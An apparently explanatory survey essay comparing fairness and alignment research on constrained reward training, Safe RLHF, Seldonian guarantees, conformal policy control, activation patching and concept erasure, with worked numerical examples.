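Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, train reward models under explicit limits on the differences between groups, using criteria from fairness research. Let p be the probability that the reward model assigns to people preferring the answer they did in fact prefer. The version of demographic parity they use requires

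|E[p | S = i] − E[p | S = j]| ≤ γ

for every pair of groups i and j, where S is a sensitive attribute and γ is the permitted gap.

This limits how much better the reward model predicts preferences for one group than for another, but it does not make the preferences fair. If raters favour stereotyped answers about women and equally stereotyped answers about men, a reward model can reproduce both and still satisfy the limit. Choi and colleagues also propose a "counterfactual fairness" constraint, but it only compares group averages among examples that share an unrestricted attribute, such as age. It doesn't measure how the same person's score would have changed if they had belonged to another group, so it differs from the requirement that Kusner and colleagues defined.

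They then ask what happens when a language model trains against the reward. If Δ is the gap between groups, π the trained model and π₀ the model before training, they prove that

Δ(π) ≤ Δ(π₀) + √(2D),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of drift that RLHF penalizes. If the initial gap is 0.05 and D is 0.02, the final gap is at most 0.25.

The bound applies to any reward model, fair or unfair, and it weakens quickly as D grows. At D = 0.5 the added term is 1, the largest possible gap between two rates. Divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so a 500-token answer reaches D = 0.5 with an average divergence of only 0.001 per token.

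Choi and colleagues also prove that a language model trained against their reward is at least as fair as one trained against an ordinary reward, up to a small error. This guarantee is relative to ordinary training, so it offers little protection if ordinary training makes a model much less fair.

The researchers tested the method on BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark in which some questions lack the information needed to answer them, so choosing a person may reveal a stereotype. For Gemma-2-2B, the bias score on these questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8 under the demographic parity constraint, while accuracy fell by less than a point. But the reward model picked the answers directly, so this does not show that a language model trained against it would also be less biased. The researchers also compared the results with the original language model, not with an unconstrained reward model trained on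 the same data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the constraint.

### Ordinary training can amplify demographic differences

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how reward training affects a language model's own answers. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is Black or white, or female or male. They labelled 1,737 pairs "invariant", meaning that both people should get essentially the same answer.

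An older approach to irrelevant cues is consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would to a clean version. Demir and colleagues cite James Chua and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned models on the reasoning the models gave for clean prompts, and Alex Irpan and colleagues (2025), who trained models to match either their responses to clean prompts or their internal activations on them. Irpan and colleagues aimed to reduce flattery and help models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. These methods need a clean prompt on which the model already behaves well, and close matching can also penalize harmless differences, such as a changed pronoun.

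Demir and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 prompts that did not mention people. They then trained it on invariant pairs using GRPO, a common method. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and training favours the answers that score above the average for that prompt.

The reward model was biased. When the researchers scored identical answers under both prompts in a pair, the answer scored higher under the white prompt 69 percent of the time and under the male prompt 74 percent of the time. The size of this bonus depended on whom the answer had been written for, which matters because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt and would not be affected by a constant bonus. Answers written for white users scored 0.33 points higher under the white prompt than under the Black one, while answers written for Black users scored only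 0.15 points higher. The reward model therefore gave some extra credit to answers tailored to the user's race, and it did the same for gender.

GRPO made the answers more helpful but also increased the differences between groups. The researchers compared it with four remedies:

- Response matching penalizes differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts.
- Reward symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts, after swapping words such as "she" and "he", and uses the average. It does not penalize disagreement, so an answer that scores 10 and 2 still beats one that scores 5 and 5.
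- Reward expectation matching pushes the average scores for the two prompts together, lowering the higher one and raising the lower one.
- Transformed reward expectation matching compares both sets of answers under the same prompt, again after swapping the demographic words.

The last remedy is needed because reward models learn only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 points to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change the training loss, so scores for different prompts have no common scale. The following average scores are invented.

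| | Answers written for the woman | Answers written for the man |
|---|---|---|
| Same advice, woman's prompt | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Same advice, man's prompt | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Tailored advice, woman's prompt | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Tailored advice, man's prompt | 5.4 | 6.0 |

If we score each person's answers only under their own prompt, the shared advice appears to have a gap of 0.3 and the tailored advice appears to have none. Both conclusions are wrong. If we compare the two sets of answers under one prompt at a time, the gap is 0 for the shared advice and 0.6 for the tailored advice. The transformed method minimizes

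½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²,

where x and x′ are the two prompts, y and y′ are answers to them, r is the reward, and τ swaps the demographic words.

Three language models rated the open-ended answers on whether the advice, assumed ability and tone would stay the same for the other group, and whether the answer included uninvited remarks about race or gender. Ordinary GRPO got the lowest scores on all four criteria, and the transformed method got the highest overall score. All the methods ended with similar rewards on prompts that did not mention people, so the remedies did little to reduce general helpfulness.

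The multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests missed much of this. On BBQ, the benchmark Choi and colleagues had used, even the model trained with ordinary GRPO appeared less biased than the starting model. Response matching did well on such tests but much worse on open-ended answers. In one example, a white user and a Black user asked how to reach a long-term savings goal. The model told the white user that race made no difference and gave general advice. It directed the Black user to Black-led institutions and churches, and said without naming a source that Black people who save regularly reach their goals "70% faster".

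Every remedy slowed the growth of bias, but none stopped it. With reward expectation matching, for example, the final gap in yes-or-no decisions was still far larger than the starting model's. The starting model was an unusually demanding standard, since its fine-tuning included no human subjects and it was not very helpful. The open-ended ratings are also noisy. Judges saw one answer at a time and had to imagine the other, and their agreement beyond chance was only fair. The word-swapping rules do not change names, and the training covered only two races and two genders, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the subtler cues in real conversations.

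### When should the answer differ?

All four remedies assume that the two people should get the same answer. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, object that fairness research has too often treated ignoring group differences as the goal. For example, the US military draft applies to men but not women, so a model that gives both the same answer about it is wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues also suggest that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may be more harmful than calling a girl one.

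Their benchmarks divide 16,000 questions into those that depend on facts, on values, and on associations between groups and other traits. Across ten models, they found that existing methods for reducing bias may backfire on questions that call for distinguishing between groups.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models can often recognize which group differences matter but fall back on equal treatment because the full question is hard. Asking models first which differences matter and then for a decision improved results across four benchmarks and ten models. If this explanation is right, further training for equal treatment could strengthen the shortcut that causes these errors.

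Demir and colleagues found some evidence of that drawback. In a second experiment, they mixed in "dependent" pairs, for which the answer should differ, and applied the remedies only to invariant pairs. After this training, the model's open-ended answers to dependent prompts were as good as before, whereas ordinary GRPO made them worse. But on multiple-choice questions that required different treatment, the transformed method was less accurate than ordinary GRPO. The remedies also made no difference to the final gap in yes-or-no decisions.

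Domain experts helped write the policy for labelling the pairs, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, applied it. Requests for notable female and notable male filmmakers are a dependent pair, while requests for cooking instructions for a Black user and a white user are an invariant pair. Requests for advice before a blind date are "agnostic", meaning that either approach is acceptable. To label a pair dependent, the reviewer had to identify specific content that should differ.

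The policy treats the savings question as invariant, but this is contestable. The policy also allows answers to differ when a request concerns resources that differ between groups, and some Black users might want to hear about a programme designed for them. Researchers can check a factual label against the law or medical evidence, but they have no comparable check for a judgement about what a user would find helpful or patronizing. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their labels rest on disputed values, and plan to release the prompt pairs without the scoring rubrics or their division of the data.

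## How do both fields make a system respect a limit while it maximizes something else?

Several of the methods described so far add a penalty to the training loss and scale that penalty by λ, a number the researchers choose. They can't tell from λ alone how large a violation will remain after training. In constrained optimization, researchers instead state how large a violation they will accept, and the algorithm searches for the λ that keeps the violation within that limit.

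### Putting a price on a gap

Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants in each of two groups and ranks each group from safest to riskiest. In group 1 it expects to earn $800 on the safest applicant and $10 less on each one after that, so it stops lending at about the 80th. In group 0 it expects to earn $400 on the safest applicant, again falling by $10 each time, so it stops at about the 40th. If it lends to n people in group 1 and m in group 0, its profit is roughly

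800n − 5n² + 400m − 5m²,

which comes to $40,000 when n = 80 and m = 40. Now suppose a regulator says that the approval rate in group 1 may exceed the rate in group 0 by at most 10 percentage points, so n − m ≤ 10. The Lagrangian method, a standard technique in optimization, moves this limit into the objective:

L = 800n − 5n² + 400m − 5m² − λ(n − m − 10).

The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, acts as a price. Each loan to group 1 costs the bank an extra λ dollars, and each loan to group 0 earns it an extra λ dollars. At a given λ, the bank does best by making n = 80 − λ/10 loans to group 1 and m = 40 + λ/10 loans to group 0, which leaves a gap of 40 − λ/5. The gap is 10 when λ = 150. The bank then lends to 65 people in group 1 and 55 in group 0, and earns $37,750.

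The price λ also measures how much profit the limit costs at the margin, which is why economists call it a shadow price. Allowing a gap of 11 points instead of 10 would raise profit by about $150.

A real bank has no such tidy formulas, so an algorithm has to find the price by going back and forth. It starts at zero, finds the most profitable policy at the current price, measures the gap, and raises the price in proportion to the excess. Here the price rises by $4 for each point above the limit:

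| Round | Price | Approved, group 1 | Approved, group 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| 2 | $120 | 68% | 52% | 16 points |
| 3 | $144 | 65.6% | 54.4% | 11.2 points |
| 4 | $148.80 | 65.1% | 54.9% | 10.2 points |

If the gap drops below the limit, the same rule lowers the price, though never below zero.

### The reductions approach

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* applies this method to yes-or-no predictions. Agarwal and colleagues write a fairness criterion as a list of inequalities, each with its own multiplier. Demographic parity becomes two inequalities for each group, which limit how far the group's approval rate can be above or below the overall rate. Equalized odds works the same way among people with the same outcome. Calibration does not fit this form, because it compares people who received the same prediction, and changing the predictor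 changes who those people are.

Once the prices are fixed, finding the best predictor is an ordinary classification problem in which some mistakes cost more than others. For demographic parity, the cost of approving an applicant from group a is

1{Y ≠ 1} + λ_a/p_a − Σλ.

The first term is 1 if approval would be a mistake and 0 otherwise, λ_a is the net Lagrange multiplier for the applicant's group, p_a is the group's share of the data, and the sum runs over all groups. The "reduction" in the title is to this problem, which any learning algorithm that accepts a separate cost for each example can train on, even one designed without fairness in mind. After each round, the method raises the multipliers on the inequalities that the latest predictor violated.

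The algorithm outputs a random mixture of the predictors from all the rounds. To see why a mixture helps, suppose the bank can choose only between a model that earns $40,000 with a 40-point gap and one that earns $30,000 with no gap. At any price below $250 per point the first model is better, and at any price above $250 the second is, so the algorithm keeps switching between them. Using the first model for a randomly chosen quarter of applicants and the second for the rest gives a gap of exactly 10 points and a profit of $32,500. The drawback is that two identical applicants can get different answers. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that picks a single predictor, but that predictor may be less accurate or slightly exceed the limit.

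They prove that the mixture is nearly as accurate as any that meets the limits, and that it nearly meets those limits on new data. The remaining error shrinks as the data grow, usually in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. For a fairness limit, the error depends on the number of examples from each group, so the guarantee is weakest for the smallest groups.

"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" tests its method on four datasets, covering incomes, reoffending, bar exam results and Dutch occupations. The method generally matched or beat the alternatives, and on all but the Dutch data it removed most of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. A method that adjusts a finished predictor's outputs also removed the disparity, but it sometimes made more errors, and it needs to know each person's group when it makes a decision. The reductions approach needs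 that information only during training.

### Helpfulness as reward, harm as cost

A chatbot that refuses every request is harmless but useless. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) treat this as the same kind of problem as the bank's. They ask people to rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to label each answer as safe or unsafe. They train a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. C should score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero.

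| | The bank | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| What training adjusts | The lending policy | The language model |
| Quantity to maximize | Profit | Average reward |
| Quantity to limit | The gap in approval rates | Average cost |
| What λ is the price of | One more point of gap | One more point of average cost |

The training problem is

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −E[R] + λ(E[C] + d),

where θ stands for the language model's parameters and −d is the highest average cost allowed. Training alternates between improving the model at the current price and adjusting the price according to a running average of recent costs. In the first of three training rounds the limit was 0, and in the later two it was −3.

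Dai and colleagues first stated a stricter requirement, that every answer to every prompt should have a cost of at most zero. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost because the stricter version is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. A model can meet the average limit and still give some clearly harmful answers. If 90 answers in a hundred have a cost of −3 and the other 10 are clearly harmful and have a cost of +20, the average is −0.7, which is within a limit of 0. The limit also doesn't apply separately to different kinds of harm. Discrimination is one of the 14 categories that annotators check, so a model could become more discriminatory and still meet the limit by becoming less violent.

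The researchers began with Alpaca-7B, a small open model. After three rounds, the share of answers that human raters flagged as harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent, and raters also found the answers more helpful. The researchers also tried seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100. Extreme values sacrificed one goal to the other, and even the middle values did worse than a λ that adjusted during training. When asked about the two qualities separately, annotators agreed with one another 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

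Dai and colleagues cite constrained Markov decision processes, a branch of operations research set out in a textbook by Eitan Altman, as the source of their method. A Markov decision process describes an agent that repeatedly observes a situation, picks an action and receives a reward, with each action affecting what happens next. The constrained version adds one or more costs and limits their expected totals. *BeaverTails*, a 2023 dataset paper that describes an early version of the method, also traces the algorithm to safe reinforcement learning. The reference list of *Safe RLHF* includes studies of bias in language models but none on fairness constraints. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* cites game theory and convex analysis. Both fields therefore drew on optimization theory, and neither borrowed the method from the other.

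### Later work on the price

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the formula from *Safe RLHF* as a test case, along with the published reward and cost models. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the formula's adjustable penalty with a fixed one.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the switching in the example of the bank with two models. Simple back-and-forth updates may converge only on average, while the latest model keeps changing. Fairness researchers can handle this by deploying a mixture of small predictors, but storing and running a mixture of many large language models would take a lot of memory and compute. The paper proposes a modified update and proves that it makes the latest model converge.

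Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged and apply the price when it answers. In one version, the model writes several answers and a program picks the one with the highest value of

r − λc,

where r is the reward and c the cost. They prove that, for the ideal policy at each price, average cost never rises as λ rises, just as the bank's gap only shrank as its price went up. A simple search on a small set of prompts can therefore find the right λ. This improved the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and choosing among complete answers came close to methods that retrain the model. A developer who wants a stricter limit can recalculate one number instead of training again.

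### Seldonian algorithms

All these methods aim at a limit, and a model trained on limited data can miss it. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, propose algorithms that control how often this happens. They call them Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Let D be the training data, a(D) the model that algorithm a returns, and g a measure of undesirable behaviour that is positive when the model exceeds the limit. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

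Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the random draw of training data, and δ is the failure rate the user accepts. If δ = 0.05, at most one run in twenty may return a model that breaks the limit. The user chooses g and δ, and the algorithm's designer has to make the guarantee hold.

An earlier version, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), explains why good intentions and plentiful data are not enough. In one invented example, a program predicts job applicants' aptitude from a résumé score, which is aptitude plus random noise. Average aptitude is 1 in one group and −1 in the other. The best-fitting line predicts aptitude as two thirds of the résumé score, so on average it underrates the first group by a third of a point and overrates the second by the same amount. This happens even though the groups are the same size and the data contain no bias, and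 more data does not help. By Ashurst and colleagues' measure, the line introduces no unfairness, because it narrows the gap between the groups from 2 points to 1.33. Thomas and colleagues instead measure whether the program's errors favour one group.

They then tested the idea on the records of 43,303 university students, predicting grades in the first three semesters from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods, including a neural network, predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95 percent.

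The same paper also applies the framework outside fairness, in a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, where the undesirable behaviour is dangerously low blood sugar. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the original treatment with three to six months of data. Thomas and colleagues add that their framework does not protect against behaviour that the user never thought to measure.

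### From grade predictions to chatbots

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the framework to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF and has four steps:

1. Data split: set aside some of the prompts for a final test.
2. Pessimistic training: maximize reward on the other prompts, under a limit stricter than the real one. The average cost plus a safety margin, K times the standard deviation of the cost, must stay below the limit. The Lagrangian method handles this step.
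3. Held-out test: run the trained model on the prompts set aside and calculate an upper bound on its true average cost.
4. Decision: return the model if the upper bound is within the limit, and otherwise return "No Solution Found". The developer can then keep the old model.

The final test needs fresh prompts because training compares a great many versions of the model and keeps one that looks safe on the training prompts, partly by luck. The upper bound in step 3 is

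average cost + t × (standard deviation) / √(number of prompts),

where t is about 1.28 for a permitted failure rate of 10 percent. Suppose the limit is 0 and the model's average cost on the test is −0.10, with a standard deviation of 4. With 4,000 prompts the upper bound is −0.02, so the model passes. With 1,000 prompts it is +0.06, and the algorithm returns nothing, although the model looks equally safe.

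The proof is short. The algorithm can return an unsafe model only if the true average cost is above the limit while the calculated upper bound is below it. By construction, the bound is wrong at most 10 percent of the time, so at most 10 percent of runs return an unsafe model. That figure counts all runs, including those that return nothing, so it does not mean that 90 percent of the models that pass are safe. If training produced only unsafe models, the test would reject at least 90 percent of them, but every model that passed would be unsafe.

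Of the methods for enforcing limits, this one transferred most clearly from fairness research to alignment research. Chittepu and colleagues cite the 2019 paper for the framework, use its definition, and follow the structure of earlier Seldonian algorithms, including some built to give fairness guarantees. Philip Thomas and Blossom Metevier worked on both those algorithms and HC-RLHF, so people who already knew the idea brought it to alignment research.

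### What the experiments establish

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, with a permitted failure rate of 10 percent. None of the 30 models exceeded the limit.

Thirty runs without a failure only just rule out a failure rate above the permitted 10 percent. If the true rate were exactly 10 percent, 30 independent runs would all succeed with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, which is 9.5 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent would take about 300 runs without a failure. Every model also passed the held-out test, so the algorithm never had to return "No Solution Found". The experiment would have produced the same results without this test, which provides the guarantee.

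A second experiment trained Llama3.2-3B under five limits, using 72,000 training examples and 4,000 more for the test. A large separate dataset then showed whether the average cost was within each limit:

| Limit on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Exceeded | Exceeded |
| HC-RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

This pattern is expected, since Safe RLHF targets the limit itself and HC-RLHF targets a point below it. But the researchers point out that each entry comes from a single run.

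A language model also compared answers from the two methods on 100 new prompts. With Llama3.2-3B, HC-RLHF won 55 comparisons on helpfulness and lost 30, and it won 46 on harmlessness and lost 29, with the rest tied. The helpfulness result is fairly convincing. The harmlessness result is less so, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 6 percent of the time if the methods were equally harmless. Results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar.

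### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to the score from a learned cost model, which can be wrong. The cost model that Dai and colleagues used for their evaluations gave the wrong safe or unsafe label to about one answer in seven. In *Safe RLHF*, training on safe and unsafe labels pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. HC-RLHF drops these labels and trains its cost model only on comparisons between answers. As with reward models, such comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a score of zero need not mark the boundary between harmful and harmless. The algorithm can therefore guarantee that the average cost is below zero without anyone knowing how much harm a cost of zero represents.

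The guarantee also depends on users' prompts resembling those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful requests may become more common after release, and that people may reword them to avoid detection. The problem is milder for a grade predictor, because next year's applicants are not trying to make it fail.

Like Safe RLHF, HC-RLHF limits only average cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that also aims to limit rare, severe harms. It compares the new model with a reference model across the whole distribution of costs, matching the mildest answers of one with the mildest of the other, and so on up to the worst. During training, the total improvement must reach a chosen minimum. Developers can give extra weight to the worst answers, for example in a medical chatbot. The method's answers were less harmful than Safe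 RLHF's, including on a separate benchmark of harmful requests, and about as helpful.

However, the total counts only improvements. Suppose a new model lowers the cost of the mildest 90 percent of answers by 1 point and raises the cost of the worst 10 percent by 50. Without extra weights, the total is 0.9, which would satisfy a requirement of 0.5 even though the average cost rises by 4.1. Chittepu and colleagues note that their measure does not by itself prove that the new distribution is better throughout. Putting most of the weight on the worst answers makes this failure less likely.

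### Limiting how far a new model departs from a safe one

HC-RLHF gives a finished model a pass or a fail. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead adjust how much of a new model's behaviour to allow. They start with an old policy, π₀, whose risk is acceptable, and a new one, π, that performs better but may be unsafe. The combined policy chooses action a in situation x with a probability proportional to

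min(π(a | x), β π₀(a | x)).

The number β caps how much more often the combined policy may take an action than the old one did. Suppose the old policy gives a certain answer 1 percent of the time and the new one 30 percent. With β = 5, the combined policy cuts the 30 percent to 5 percent, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The combined policy matches the old one when β is very small and the new one when β is very large.

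The method can choose β using only records of the old policy's behaviour. If the combined policy would take a recorded action three times as often as the old one did, that record counts three times in the risk estimate. The method starts with the smallest β and raises it step by step, stopping before the estimated risk plus an allowance for the unknown next case exceeds the user's limit α. If no increase is acceptable, the old policy stays in place, which is more useful than returning "No Solution Found".

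Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the choice of β would change if one record were different. This is a promise about the average over both situations and possible sets of records. HC-RLHF makes a stronger kind of promise, that for at least 90 percent of possible datasets the algorithm will not return a model whose average cost is too high. Both depend on the situations staying the same. The proof for conformal policy control also assumes exact weights for the records, which would take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

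The paper cites Thomas and colleagues only to note that stronger guarantees are possible. Its method comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that attaches error rates to predictions, so it is not another method borrowed from fairness research.

In one test of policy control, a program chose which examples to learn from while avoiding forbidden ones. It kept violations at the 20 percent limit, and its predictions were sometimes more accurate than without a limit. In another test, a tiny language model proposed sequences for a simulated version of protein design. Without a limit, more than 80 percent of its proposals soon became unusable. Moderate limits, which still allowed more than 60 percent of proposals to fail, improved the best results because the model wasted fewer attempts. That failure rate is reasonable when failures only waste laboratory samples, but far too high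 when they are harmful answers. An experiment on medical questions used a related method to remove doubtful claims from answers that a chatbot had already written, so the paper does not test policy control on a chatbot.

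## Which methods for looking inside models came from the study of bias?

The methods for enforcing a limit are based on a model's outputs, so they don't show where inside the model an unwanted behaviour arises. To find out, alignment researchers now use two techniques that owe much to earlier work on gender bias. One copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find the parts responsible for a behaviour. The other removes information about an attribute from the internal values.

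The models in this work are mostly transformers, which turn each word into a long list of numbers and revise the list in a series of layers. The numbers are called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. Components called attention heads move information from one word to another.

### Which parts carry gender?

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, gave versions of the language model GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that". They measured bias as the probability of the pronoun that defies the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it:

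y = P(he) / P(she).

In the worked example, these probabilities are 3.1 and 22.4 percent, so y is 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes them to 31.5 and 2.4 percent and raises y to 13.1. The total effect of the swap is the proportional change in y, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

Causal mediation analysis divides such an effect by route. Pearl's example is a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which then affects their recovery. Vig and colleagues put a neuron or an attention head in the place of the aspirin:

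- Indirect effect: leave "nurse" in the prompt, but set the component to the value it has when the prompt says "man".
- Direct effect: change the prompt to "man", but hold the component at its "nurse" value.

If the transplanted value raised y from 0.14 to 0.28, the component's indirect effect would be 1.

These are nested counterfactuals, like the path-specific effects that fairness researchers estimate for people. But a researcher can calculate them for a network without untestable assumptions, by running the same sentence through it repeatedly and setting any position to any value.

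In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, changing about 4 percent of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them. The neurons also interacted, since changing them all at once had an effect of 112.3, while their separate indirect effects added up to only 4.0.

This test has a flaw, because writing "he" after "the man said that" is ordinary grammar. A model that was equally likely to call a nurse "he" or "she" would still show a total effect of about 12. The neurons the test finds may therefore represent gender in general, not only the stereotype.

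The test for attention heads avoids this. Its prompts include "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model can continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". The researchers swapped "she" for "he", which should make no difference to a model without stereotypes. Changing just ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing them all.

Vig and colleagues cite Pearl for the method and Kusner and colleagues for counterfactual fairness, the principle that biased models violate. So the problem came from fairness research and the mathematics from causal inference.

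### From pronouns to facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used mediation analysis to find where a model recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs:

1. Clean run: the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
2. Corrupted run: they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
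3. Restored run: they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved activation, in one layer and at one word. They then measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the model's original answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last word recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the drop.

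This analysis clearly came from the study of bias. Meng and colleagues cite Vig's paper when they introduce the analysis, and they describe that paper as work on biased gender assumptions. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both papers, and an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy supported three of the four researchers on Meng's paper.

Overwriting activations with values from another run is now called activation patching. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, used a variant called path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Path patching changes what one component passes to another along chosen routes only. They used it to explain how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and attributed most of this behavior to 26 attention heads. They state that path patching generalizes Vig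 and colleagues' use of mediation analysis.

Activation patching also draws on work outside the study of bias. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace interventions on neurons to studies from 2017 and 2018, including work on grammar and on image generators, and credit Vig's paper with making the approach widely popular. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats activation patching as another name for the interchange intervention, and cites a 2020 paper by Atticus Geiger and colleagues for it alongside Vig's. Alignment researchers therefore took from the study of bias the idea of treating a model's parts as mediators and measuring their indirect effects, but copying activations between runs was already in use elsewhere.

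### Restoring and breaking give different answers

Vig and colleagues inserted an altered value into an ordinary run, while Meng's team restored an ordinary value in a damaged run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that these two methods are not interchangeable. Restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, while altering it tests whether it is necessary.

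Suppose two heads carry the same information, and the output is 1 when the model behaves normally and 0 when it doesn't.

| | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from restoring one head in a corrupted run | 1 | 0 |
| Loss from corrupting one head in a clean run | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction (loss minus gain) | −1 | 1 |

A researcher who corrupts only one head at a time would conclude that neither of two interchangeable heads matters. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2, where "backup" heads take over copying the name only when the usual heads are disabled.

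Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the two scores always differ by this interaction, which measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. The rank correlation between the two scores for heads was only 0.60 on the gender-bias data from Vig's paper, and 0.15 on the task with Mary and John in a larger GPT-2.

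The interaction tends to be small when the two prompts are nearly the same, which may be why Vig and colleagues saw little of it when they swapped a single pronoun. Vaidvanathan and colleagues don't recommend discarding the interaction, because scores without it miss heads that matter only in combination. An auditor looking for the source of a bias or other unwanted behaviour would do better to patch in both directions and investigate the components for which the two results differ.

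### Removing an attribute

Concept erasure changes a model's internal representation so that a chosen attribute can no longer be read from it. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues published an early method that removed the direction between words such as "he" and "she" from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2019 that much of the gender information remained in the embeddings.

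Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, instead use the data to determine what to remove. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then projects the data to remove the direction the classifier used. It repeats these steps until no new linear classifier predicts the attribute better than guessing.

Take a representation with only two numbers and four equally common kinds of people:

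| Group | Original | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| 0 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 1 | (1, −3) | (−1, −3) |
| 1 | (7, 3) | (5, 3) |

In the original data, the first number minus the second is 0 in group 0 and 4 in group 1, so a linear classifier can separate the groups perfectly. Removing that direction leaves only the average of the two numbers, which is −1 or 1 in group 0 and −1 or 5 in group 1. The groups still have different means, so a second classifier can find a pattern. Removing that classifier's direction too leaves none of the original information.

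LEACE, the method in the last column, avoids this loss. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that linear predictors can learn nothing about an attribute exactly when every group has the same average representation. For an attribute with two values, their formula comes to

r(x) = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d],

where μ is the overall mean, Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, and d is the difference between the group means. Each point moves only along the line joining those means. Here d = (4, 0), so the second number stays the same and the first becomes its best linear estimate from the second, x₂ + 2. Both groups then average (2, 0).

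Of all the linear edits that equalize the means, LEACE changes the data least. Here the average squared change is 4, compared with 9 if we set everybody's first number to 2. The difference can be large in real models. When the goal was to remove information about parts of speech from BERT, 20 rounds of the older method removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information readable, while LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions.

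Equal means also give every linear score the same average in each group, which is a form of the fairness criterion called demographic parity. Shauli Ravfogel worked on both methods, and each paper tested its method on predicting people's professions from short biographies. In the *LEACE* test, the typical gap between the shares of men and women whose profession was correctly predicted fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

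### What erasure leaves behind

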